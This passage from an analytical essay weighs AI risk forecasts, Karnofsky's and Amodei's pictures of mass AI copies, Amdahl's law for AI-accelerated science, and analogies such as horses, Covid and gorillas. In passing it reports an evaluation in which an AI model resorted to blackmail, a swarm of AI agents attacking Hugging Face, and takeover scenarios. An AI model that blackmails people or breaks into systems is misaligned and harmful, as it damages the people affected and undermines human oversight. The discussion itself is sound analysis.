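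People can also react less than they expected to. They get used to things, and when an AI wins a mathematics medal while they sit in the same apartment with the same back pain, they conclude that it can't be the frightening thing they had in mind. Carlsmith also allows that the earlier fear may have been excessive. He insists that if he would take his future self's fear as a reason to worry now, he has to take his future self's calm as a reason for comfort. This is fair, but the calm could come from learning or only from habit, as with people's reaction to computer chess. If it comes from habit, he should trust it no more than the fear of flying.

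Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be worse than patients find it. If people also overestimate how strongly they will react to AI, the 50 percent in Carlsmith's example may be too high, and some of the gap between 18 and 42 percent would disappear.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Carlsmith imagines someone who insists on knowing the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, and the person points out that your credence has just grown ten-billion-fold, which you should have thought practically impossible. The objection is silly because you never had a worked-out set of beliefs about potatoes and were just making up a very small number. Carlsmith thinks the risk from AI is different enough to be worth estimating, but he warns against applying the mathematics too strictly to people who are only guessing.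 Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Carlsmith's own worry changes from day to day. A commenter used the rule to work out how unlikely such swings should be. A rise from 20 percent to 30 can have at most a two-thirds chance. The return to 20 percent can have at most a seven-eighths chance, because it raises credence in safety from 70 percent to 80. Ten such round trips should happen at most about once in 200 cases, yet plenty of people swing like this every month. Grace's explanation is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. If she is right, the average of someone's good and bad days is probably a better estimate than either.

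When someone finds that she has broken the rule, Carlsmith advises her to say "oops" rather than keep her new estimate low to fit the old one, which may simply have been wrong. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a correction. A faulty method of adjusting the estimate for outside considerations had made the risk look more than ten times smaller. Most of the increase came from fixing the method, and only a modest part from new evidence.

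### Reactions to the models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released the real GPT-6, called Astra, in September 2026. The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), panic spread online when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the risk of extinction at 10 or 20 percent, or far higher. Carlsmith would not fault most of these people, because they hadn't known what the researchers thought and were responding to new information.

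Mowshowitz writes in *AI #185* that a "preference cascade" had begun before Coxon resigned. In a preference cascade, people say in public what they already believed in private because others have started to say it. To the extent that this happened, talk about extinction increased much more than belief in it did, so the amount of talk is a poor measure of how many people changed their minds.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a clearer case of what Carlsmith describes. Its writer read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe in 2022, found it intellectually convincing, and did little about it. The danger felt real to the writer only in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the writer had expected. People who worry about AI had warned for years that agents might get out of control,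 so anyone who believed them should have thought such an incident had a fair chance of happening and worried accordingly. But the writer could still have learned something from the incident if it came sooner, or was more serious, than they had thought likely. Joshua Saxe, who works in computer security, said we should be alarmed by the attack but not surprised. By Carlsmith's rule, people who weren't surprised should have been nearly as alarmed before it happened.

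Other people barely reacted. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited Congress soon after the attack, a reporter asked whether it had come up, and he answered "not really". When news of Anthropic's Claude Mythos came out in the spring, a commentator quoted in *AI #162* thought it was too early to change any forecasts, since AI was already moving very fast. Someone following Carlsmith's advice would respond this way to a model about as good as she expected, but someone who had merely stopped paying attention might say the same thing.

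Politicians' concern doesn't seem to follow the technology closely. Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that AI's opportunities, not its risks, drove many political decisions in 2025 and 2026, although he thinks we are considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but if he is right, better models don't reliably make people more worried. Someone who wants to predict her own reaction should therefore also ask what her friends and the newspapers will be saying when the machines arrive.

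Some researchers try to produce the reaction early. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that an exercise in which an AI model resorted to blackmail was meant to give results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. For those people, the exercise is evidence that a model can behave this way. But researchers looking for a striking example will probably find one, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use, and someone who already knew they could has no reason to raise her estimate.

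None of these people is known to have written down beforehand how they would react, so nobody can say how much of the change was predictable. Anyone can do this for the next model by writing down what they expect it to do, their credence in catastrophe if it does, and their credence if it doesn't. They can then check whether their current credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

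A more accurate estimate of the risk is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to do with it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that warnings like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure how to act. Carlsmith doesn't recommend dwelling on horrors. He separates the question of how likely a catastrophe is from how to live with the answer, and he thinks making the danger more vivid can do some people more harm than good.

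## Imagining millions of human-level machines working at high speed

Carlsmith asks how we would react to meeting one impressive machine, but if a machine can do a skilled person's job, its owner has little reason to run only one. Each new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Training a leading AI model takes months, and after that each new copy needs only a computer to run on. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the chips a company uses to train such a model could later run millions of copies of it.

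The copies could also work longer and faster than people do. An office worker works about 40 of the week's 168 hours. A program no cleverer than she is could do 4.2 times as much each week by working nonstop at her speed, and 42 times as much by working nonstop at ten times her speed.

Copying a machine and speeding it up help with different jobs. A thousand copies can check a thousand contracts at once, but if every step of a proof depends on the one before, finishing it much sooner requires a machine that thinks faster.

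### The Duplicator

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. Calvin walks in, and two identical Calvins walk out. In Karnofsky's version, a copy starts with the original's current state of mind, or an earlier one if the original prefers, and functions normally, unlike the evil or decaying copies in films. Anyone can make as many copies as they like, but each one costs something.

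He first considers people whose time is scarce. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company and make decisions as he would. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, could follow up every idea she now has no time for, and others could take up physics. Copies of the president could meet any voter who wanted to talk.

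The larger effect comes from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output can support more people, who have more ideas. In the growth models Karnofsky relies on, this loop makes the economy grow faster and faster. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has since been roughly constant. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because people could turn money directly into more workers.

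In Karnofsky's example, 100 people each produce one unit a year. Ten units buy one duplicate of a person, and the 100 people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent. If nobody dies, people keep having ideas at the same rate per person, and the ideas stay as valuable, the economy grows by 15.5 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the tenth and 97 percent in the fourteenth, and more than triples in the sixteenth.

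Ideas usually get harder to find, and Karnofsky accounts for this in his drawings. In them, two people each have an idea that doubles the food supply, which rises from 2 units to 8, enough to feed eight people. Those eight people each have a less valuable idea that increases the supply by only half, but the supply still reaches 205 units. Growth keeps accelerating as long as the number of people grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

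The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century. Karnofsky thinks it could double every year or month with a Duplicator, until it ran short of a resource such as energy or atoms. He acknowledges that economists disagree about whether past growth fits the accelerating model. His argument also depends heavily on the price of a copy. If a duplicate in his example cost 1,000 units instead of ten, the explosion would take about 80 years instead of about 16.

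Software would be much easier to copy than Calvin. In the sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky points out that people who existed as software could be "instantly and accurately copied". But unlike Calvin's copies, who have hands and can pour concrete and run a laboratory, copies on a computer could only think, write and give instructions. Until there are good robots, humans would have to build the computers they run on.

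### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei imagines a more capable worker than Karnofsky does. His model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials. It can work alone on a task for weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. Its copies can work on different tasks or collaborate, and he calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

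| | Karnofsky's Duplicator | Amodei's country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Any living person | A model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner |
| Number of copies | No limit, but each has a cost | Millions in 2024, 50 million in 2026 |
| Speed | Human | 10 to 100 times human in 2024, ten times in 2026 |
| Bodies | Yes | None, but they can control robots and laboratory equipment |
| Supposed result | The economy doubles every year or month | Decades of medical progress within ten years, and a threat to national security |

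The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's main prediction, that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This is slower than millions of fast, human-level machines might suggest. Amodei rejects both the idea that such machines would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use once it runs out of planes. Scientific progress might similarly be limited by experiments that take months, uncollected data, or systems too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and physics can also limit it.

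Amodei is still optimistic about biology because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes.

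This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one discovery tend to get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. Part of the delay with CRISPR was also due to a lack of data. Researchers worked out that bacteria use it against viruses when they matched pieces of bacterial DNA to viral DNA. They could do this only after other people had sequenced enough viruses, so a genius in 1990 would have had much less to compare.

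In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses the same picture as a warning. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to think ten times as fast as we do. The adviser has to ask whether the country is hostile, whether terrorists could use its people as mercenaries, and whether a dictator or company controls it. Even if it only wants to trade, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and its inventions could change the world too fast for anyone to adjust. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

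The word "country" makes some of these worries seem more natural than others. Countries have governments and interests, so it is easy to ask whether this one is hostile. Copies of an AI model might instead work on millions of unrelated jobs for different customers, with no common purpose. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to alien. Their number might also grow quickly. At 25-fold a year, the rate Forethought estimates for AI research effort, 50 million would become 1.25 billion in a year.

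### A century in a decade, and five centuries in five years

Other writers leave out the machines and imagine living through the change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for Forethought, describes a century of events compressed into ten years, beginning in 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

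In this sped-up history, the Cuban missile crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he thought the US government would have chosen a different and much riskier course in the real crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

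But this version speeds up everything except people's ability to think. The real crisis lasted thirteen days partly because ships take days to reach Cuba, and faster science wouldn't make them sail ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that some things would stay slow, and they also offer a version in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Kennedy would still have thirteen days, but he would be awake for less than 22 hours of them. This illustration is better because it compares how much happens with how much time people have to think about it.

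In Kokotajlo's version, you are an ordinary person living in England from 1520 to 2020, but you experience time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. In February of the first year, Henry VIII breaks with Rome, and the country changes its religion several times by the end of May. But in December you still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March and the telephone in July. The Wright brothers fly in November, and by the end of December several of your friends have died in the First World War.

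Kokotajlo wants to convey what it might be like to live among AIs that think 100 times as fast as we do. The uneventful first year in his analogy usefully shows that a century of other people's thinking can pass without changing how anyone cooks or travels. But the engineers who built the railways had years for physical work as well as for thinking. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast will still wait as long as we do for steel to cool, and the wait will seem 100 times as long to it. If progress depends on experiments, five years with such an AI could contain far less than 500 years of progress.

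### From the picture to the forecast

A summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same compression to the next hundred years and adds, "This is in fact what we should expect to see." Its writers support this forecast by comparing growth rates. AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, against about 4 percent for human effort, so they say AI effort is growing 600 times faster. The comparison doesn't show which of the two is larger today. The forecast also depends on AI effort catching up with human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades.

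Ten times as many researchers would speed up science less than tenfold, because some of them would duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries would soon be gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard kind of economic model that includes both effects to calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. Human research effort, growing at 4 percent a year, increases only about 1.5-fold in a decade.

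In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer scale up training when AI catches up with human researchers, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of improving its own software. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which the model converts into more than three hundred years of progress. Returns in the model diminish steeply, since more than 16,000 times as much effort as in the 600-fold case produces only about three times as much progress. The forecast would therefore hold even if AI grew much more slowly than they expect.

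The argument is weaker if thinking isn't what limits science. The basic model treats progress as a matter of thought alone, so MacAskill and Moorhouse round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They then compare the 10,000-fold increase they need with an expected increase of at least ten billion-fold. Their conservative scenario gives only ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times what they need. But the factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, even a billion times as much thought may do little to speed up science.

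### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps less and less, because the remaining part soon takes up nearly all the time. If p is the share of the original time spent on the part that a machine speeds up, and s is how many times faster the machine does that part, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a laboratory project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and 50 spent waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in half a day, so the project takes 50.5 days, about half as long as before. If thinking took up 90 of the 100 days, the project would take 10.9 days with the machine.

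| Share of the work that speeds up (p) | Overall speed-up if that part goes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 91% | 10.1 | 11 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so if AI works 100 times as fast as people, it has to take over about 91 percent of the work. If it has taken over 90 percent, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Beyond 100 times human speed, the AI's speed therefore matters much less than whether people still have to wait for cells to grow.

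Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. A machine that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

### Whether more thought can shorten the experiments

The same vaccine also shows that the slow part of a job can be shortened, even without machines that think faster. New vaccines normally took many years to test, but governments paid for trials and factories in advance, and companies carried out steps in parallel instead of one after another.

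Amdahl's formula treats the slow part as fixed, but more thought could shorten it. Suppose the 50 days of waiting in the laboratory project consist of ten experiments of five days each. If better planning cuts these to two, the wait falls to 10 days and the whole project takes 10.5 days with the fast machine, which raises the speed-up from two to 9.5. If none of the ten experiments depends on another, the laboratory could also run them all at once, as long as it has ten incubators and enough people to look after them.

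Calculation can sometimes replace an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that doing the same by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. AI researchers could also get more out of old data. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and in a field without such data, researchers would have to collect it first. Amodei gives particle physics as an example. Its theorists have plenty of ideas but too little data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

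MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. They argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less impressive, because a century's worth of progress could then leave cancer treatment unchanged.

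The delay is easier to calculate for new drugs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Suppose that from 2030 AI lets researchers find candidates ten times as fast, but approval still takes seven and a half years. By 2040, regulators will have finished reviewing only the candidates found in the first two and a half years, which is 25 years' worth at the old rate. If approval takes four years, they will have finished reviewing 60 years' worth. Both figures assume that the agencies can handle ten times as many applications, but Amodei expects AI to overload the approval system unless governments reform it.

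He thinks much of the delay is avoidable. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and simulations might replace some animal tests. Regulators could also accept early signs that a drug works instead of waiting for the final outcome. This would help most with slow diseases such as dementia, though researchers might first have to follow patients for years to learn which signs to trust.

Physical equipment also takes time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", but expect robots to get better and cheaper until they can build more robots and the factories that make them. They compare robots with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. If robots follow the same pattern, a tenfold fall in price requires the total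 number ever built to grow about 150-fold. More thought might lower prices with less production, but the first robots able to build others would still have to come from factories that people run.

### Whether faster coding produces more software

Programming should be the work in which the physical world slows machines down least, and they already do a lot of it. According to Amodei, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. But programmers also decide what to build, read other people's code and find out why something broke. If writing code takes 30 percent of a programmer's week and AI does it instantly, the whole job goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

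In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where METR allowed AI, but afterwards thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original study took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. Many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the true gain was probably larger.

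Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more changes into their code. The time they spent reviewing changes rose by 91 percent, and Faros found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. These teams chose to use AI heavily, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, this is what Amdahl's law predicts when one step speeds up and the next doesn't.

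These figures describe older tools. In METR's more recent pilot, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model that was already good. AI can also take over reviewing, which raises p. But none of these studies measured whether users got more good software. Amodei mentions teams of a few people who have built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and their products are certainly finished. He doesn't say how many similar teams failed, or how many such businesses would have been built without AI.

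### Uneven abilities

Because present models' abilities are so uneven, a company that ran a million copies of one would have plenty of some skills and none of others. For example, METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and a thousand times as many might have taken longer to read without being any more useful.

Karnofsky and Amodei avoid this problem by definition, since a copy of Doudna can do everything Doudna can. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but it means their conclusions apply only once machines have no important weaknesses left, which could be long after machines do most research tasks better than people.

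Quantity can sometimes make up for quality. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success and a computer can check the result, 5,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce a correct proof, without anyone having to judge which attempts look promising. This works much less well for choosing a research topic, because the only way to check a choice may be to spend three years on it.

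### Copies that make the same mistakes

That example works only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model often aren't. Suppose three people each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote, the majority is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. If copies of a model have the same error rate but always make the same mistakes, their vote is still wrong 10 percent of the time, whether there are three copies or 50 million.

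Einstein never accepted that quantum mechanics was complete. A million copies of him in 1930 could have done far more work than he did, but they would have shared his doubts and might have spent decades looking for an alternative to a theory that worked. Physics benefited from people who disagreed with him.

Karnofsky imagines copies of Beyoncé who become less alike over time as they live different lives and specialise in different kinds of music, until listeners prefer one of them to the original. Developers can similarly train some copies of a model for particular tasks, or mix models from several companies. Experiments can also help correct mistakes that every copy shares, by showing that a prediction was wrong. But all this takes time or money, and models that learned from much the same text may still have some of the same blind spots.

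### Demand and coordination

Some people are scarce only because there is one of them. Copies of the president could meet every voter, but people want to meet the president partly because so few can. If two copies disagreed about sending troops, someone would have to decide which one the army obeys. Karnofsky says Beyoncé's copies could make as many albums as the market could support, which may not be many, since listeners would have no more time than before.

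Research doesn't run into this limit as quickly. A hundred cures for a hundred diseases are all worth having, and people can use a discovery any number of times. But each cure needs patients for its trial, and a rare disease may have too few for more than one trial at a time.

People in large groups also spend a lot of time talking to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 1,000 people form 499,500, which is one reason organisations have managers. Copies would have an advantage because they start with the same knowledge, so a copy of Pichai wouldn't need a meeting to find out what Pichai thinks. The 1,000 subagents behind Fable 5.2's operating system suggest that software can manage a large group, at least on a project where a computer can test the parts. A drug company would be harder to manage this way, because its departments may not find out for years whether they were right.

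### Picturing AI as an employee

All these pictures make AI easier to imagine by treating it as people, which is a way of projecting the present onto the future. Karnofsky complains that films about the future show holograms and flying cars but "the same kinds of people we see today". His Duplicator also keeps people the same, though he does this deliberately to isolate the effect of copying. He expects digital people to change the world even more than the Duplicator would.

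Imagining AIs as employees can make them seem too much like us. Unlike an employee, an AI could be restarted a hundred times from the same saved state, or train for the equivalent of a million years in a field that is five years old. The comparison can also lead us to assume that AIs have abilities they may lack, such as learning a job over several months from colleagues who never write anything down.

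Measuring AI in human researchers has the same problem. AlphaFold did work that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate at millions of researcher-years, but it couldn't have filled in for any of those researchers for an afternoon. A later system might do the work of 10,000 people in checking proofs but be unable to calm a frightened patient in a trial. A single count of "AI researchers" hides which tasks will hold up the research.

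An AI company also doesn't need anything like a staff. It could run one copy of an AI at 3 a.m. and 40,000 at 9 a.m., merge what they had learned, and shut most of them down before noon.

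## Analogies with earlier inventions, epidemics and species

Besides treating AI as an employee, writers have compared it to the steam engine, to the tractors and cars that replaced horses, to the coronavirus, and to a species more intelligent than ours. These comparisons lead to very different expectations, so people need a way to tell which to trust.

### How to test an analogy

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and some have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain the work of philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the similarities between two cases from the connections within each. Reid listed similarities between Earth and Mars, but he didn't explain what having a moon has to do with supporting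 life.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, developed her approach further. Together, their work suggests three questions to ask about any analogy:

1. In what respects do we know that the two cases are alike?
2. In the familiar case, what connects those respects to the feature we want to infer? Usually this is a cause.
3. Does the new case differ in some way that would break the connection?

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a synthetic compound with a chemical structure like morphine's. Their tails curved into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would also relieve pain, and it did. His analogy was better than Reid's because a drug's structure affects what it does in the body.

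Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica, but the argument for life is stronger for that period because cold makes life harder.

Requiring a known cause can be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on particular facts. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula. The three questions still help identify which facts matter.

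It also matters how much an analogy is supposed to prove. Darwin thought the comparison with animal breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", but that was enough to make the idea worth investigating.

### A pump in a coal mine

Newman's *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* quotes Derek Thompson's analogy between AI and the steam engine. Someone in 1780 could have correctly called the steam engine a mine pump and missed nearly everything that mattered about it. People who call AI a tool for writing emails and code may be making the same mistake.

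The analogy is strongest when it explains why the steam engine spread. An engine turns heat into motion, and mills, ships and factories all needed motion. Early engines burned so much coal that they were worth running mainly at mines, but James Watt and others cut their fuel use and adapted them to turn wheels. An observer in 1780 who knew that mills ran on water could have worked out that a cheaper engine would be useful in many other places. Likewise, nearly every organisation needs people to read, write, plan and calculate, so a machine that did these things cheaply and well would spread far beyond its first uses.

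This connection depends on the machine becoming good enough at tasks other than its first. The steam engine did, but many inventions that impressed people never found such wide uses. The hot-air balloon amazed Paris in 1783, and people now use it mostly for pleasure trips. Newman himself mentions the Segway, which was supposed to transform urban transport. Thompson chose the steam engine knowing how it turned out, so his comparison shows that early uses can be a bad guide to later ones, but not how often.

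The steam engine is also a poor guide to how fast AI could spread. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added little to British productivity growth before 1830, half a century after Thompson's imaginary visit to the mine. AI could spread much faster, since companies can send software to customers in seconds, but hospitals and courts may still take years to reorganise their work around it.

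### Horses and engines

In 1915, 25 million horses worked in American farming and transport. By 1960 there were 3 million. Newman takes these figures from the investor Albert Wenger, who explains that horses no longer outperformed machines in any use. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1952 that the same could happen to people.

At first, steam engines increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced them on long journeys, but horses still brought passengers and goods to the station, and the number of horses in America kept growing. In 1870, someone could have concluded from experience that engines always create new work for horses. That stopped being true once trucks and tractors could do the remaining jobs too. People who expect technology to keep creating jobs for humans because it always has may be making the same mistake.

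The connection between better machines and lost work is fairly clear. A farmer keeps a workhorse only if its work is worth more than its feed and stable, and he won't pay more for that work than a tractor would cost him. Restrepo and Kulveit argue that if machines can do the whole job, their cost limits wages in a similar way. In 2023 Newman estimated that running GPT-4 at the speed of human thought would cost $4.80 an hour, though he thought a system that could replace most workers might cost more or less.

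Unlike horses, people can change occupation, own property and vote. Changing occupation has protected workers many times because there was always something machines couldn't do. It would no longer protect them if machines could do every job.

A more important difference is that people can own property. Some could live on the profits from the machines if the law still protected their shares, and the rest could vote to tax the owners. Newman worries that voters would lose their other means of pressure, since strikes don't work against employers who need no workers, but a functioning democracy could still redistribute the income.

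The horse analogy therefore gives a good reason to expect wages to fall if machines can do everything more cheaply, but a much weaker reason to expect people to become poor or disappear. Horse numbers also rose again after 1960, which complicates the analogy. The United States now has more than six million horses, mostly for riding, racing and showing, because people with money enjoy them. Newman similarly expects people to keep paying for human musicians and athletes, though that would employ only a small part of the population.

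### The weeks before lockdown

In March 2023, the journalist Ezra Klein compared AI's progress to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that in September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, likened talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to the pandemic, when commentators ignored an exponential trend that was already visible.

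In the most widely read version, *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, wrote that we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He said he could describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app finished, and that lawyers and accountants were about to have the same experience.

These writers are right that people can overlook exponential growth even when the figures are public, as the coronavirus experiments also showed. Staying silent about such growth can do harm. Aaronson (2020), in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, wrote that being too afraid to warn friends about a deadly exponential was worse than the embarrassment of being wrong. But even if people would miss such growth in AI, it doesn't follow that AI will keep growing that way.

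Epidemiologists had a good reason to expect Covid cases to keep growing. Early in 2020, each infected person infected two or three others, who each did the same about five days later. The number of people whom one case infects is

R = R₀ × s

where R₀ is the number when everyone is susceptible, and s is the share of people who still are. Cases grow as long as R is above 1. If R₀ is 3, growth stops once two-thirds of people are immune, because R is then 3 × ⅓ = 1. It can also stop much sooner if people avoid each other, which is largely what ended the first wave in many countries. Knowing how the virus spread told epidemiologists both why cases were growing and what could stop them.

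Shumer suggests that AI could play this role by helping to build better AI. The longer version of his essay, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), cites Amodei's claim that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If so, each improvement would speed up the next, much as each infection causes more infections.

How far this would go depends on the size of each further improvement. Suppose a 10 percent gain in ability helps researchers achieve another 5 percent, which leads to another 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains add up to only 20 percent. If each gain instead leads to one at least as large, they keep adding up until something runs out, such as chips, electricity or useful ideas. Epidemiologists could estimate R within weeks by counting cases and tracing contacts, but nobody has a comparably good estimate for AI. METR's pilot found that a newer model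 made people faster at one research task, but we can't infer from this how much better the next model will be as a result.

Money could also drive the growth, since better models attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips. That can't continue indefinitely either, because AI companies can't spend more than the whole economy produces.

When nobody has measured the mechanism behind a trend, people have to rely on the shape of the curve, and an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. The same data can therefore easily support opposite forecasts. Some researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's early data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over, but METR's later measurements kept doubling every few months, and the slowdown did not come when the researchers expected it.

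Coogan raises other objections to Shumer in *AI Is Not Covid*. He points out that the virus's spread was limited because there are only eight billion people. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially for now, but expects its effects on daily life to come as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. He adds that anyone could catch Covid, whereas his surgeon friend's patients still want a person to operate on them.

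Pavón argues in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid spread regardless of institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation and purchasing departments. This is a good reason to expect law firms to change more slowly than software. It is less reassuring about accidents and attacks, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing anyone to approve a purchase.

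Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, complain that the comparison makes people afraid of a tool that anyone can use to build things. They may be right that it frightens readers, but it could still be accurate.

Covid changed the world much faster than even Shumer expects AI to. He recalls the world changing in about three weeks, but expects AI to disorient people over the next two to five years, which is 35 to 85 times as long. Read, in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, suggests deindustrialisation and the internet as better precedents. Both took decades, and he thinks anyone who watched only the main economic statistics might have missed their largest effects, which were social and political.

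### Gorillas and aliens

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the risk that machines will put humans in a similar position "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the ancestors of humans, and this went badly for gorillas. Few people wish them harm, but people cleared forests because they wanted the land.

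Russell has also imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying that it is out of the office. He thinks we would in fact take such a message very seriously, and that we should treat the arrival of more capable machines the same way. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe future AIs as in effect a "totally new species". In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on that site, they argue that these AIs will probably have goals that differ from ours in important ways.

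Gorillas suffered because humans were more intelligent, wanted things that conflicted with what gorillas needed, and had nobody to stop them. If every human had cared above all about gorillas, our intelligence would have been good for them. The analogy supports the claim that a more capable group *can* take control of a weaker group's future. The claim that AI *will* do so, and that we will suffer for it, also requires showing that AIs will have goals that conflict with ours and the freedom to pursue them.

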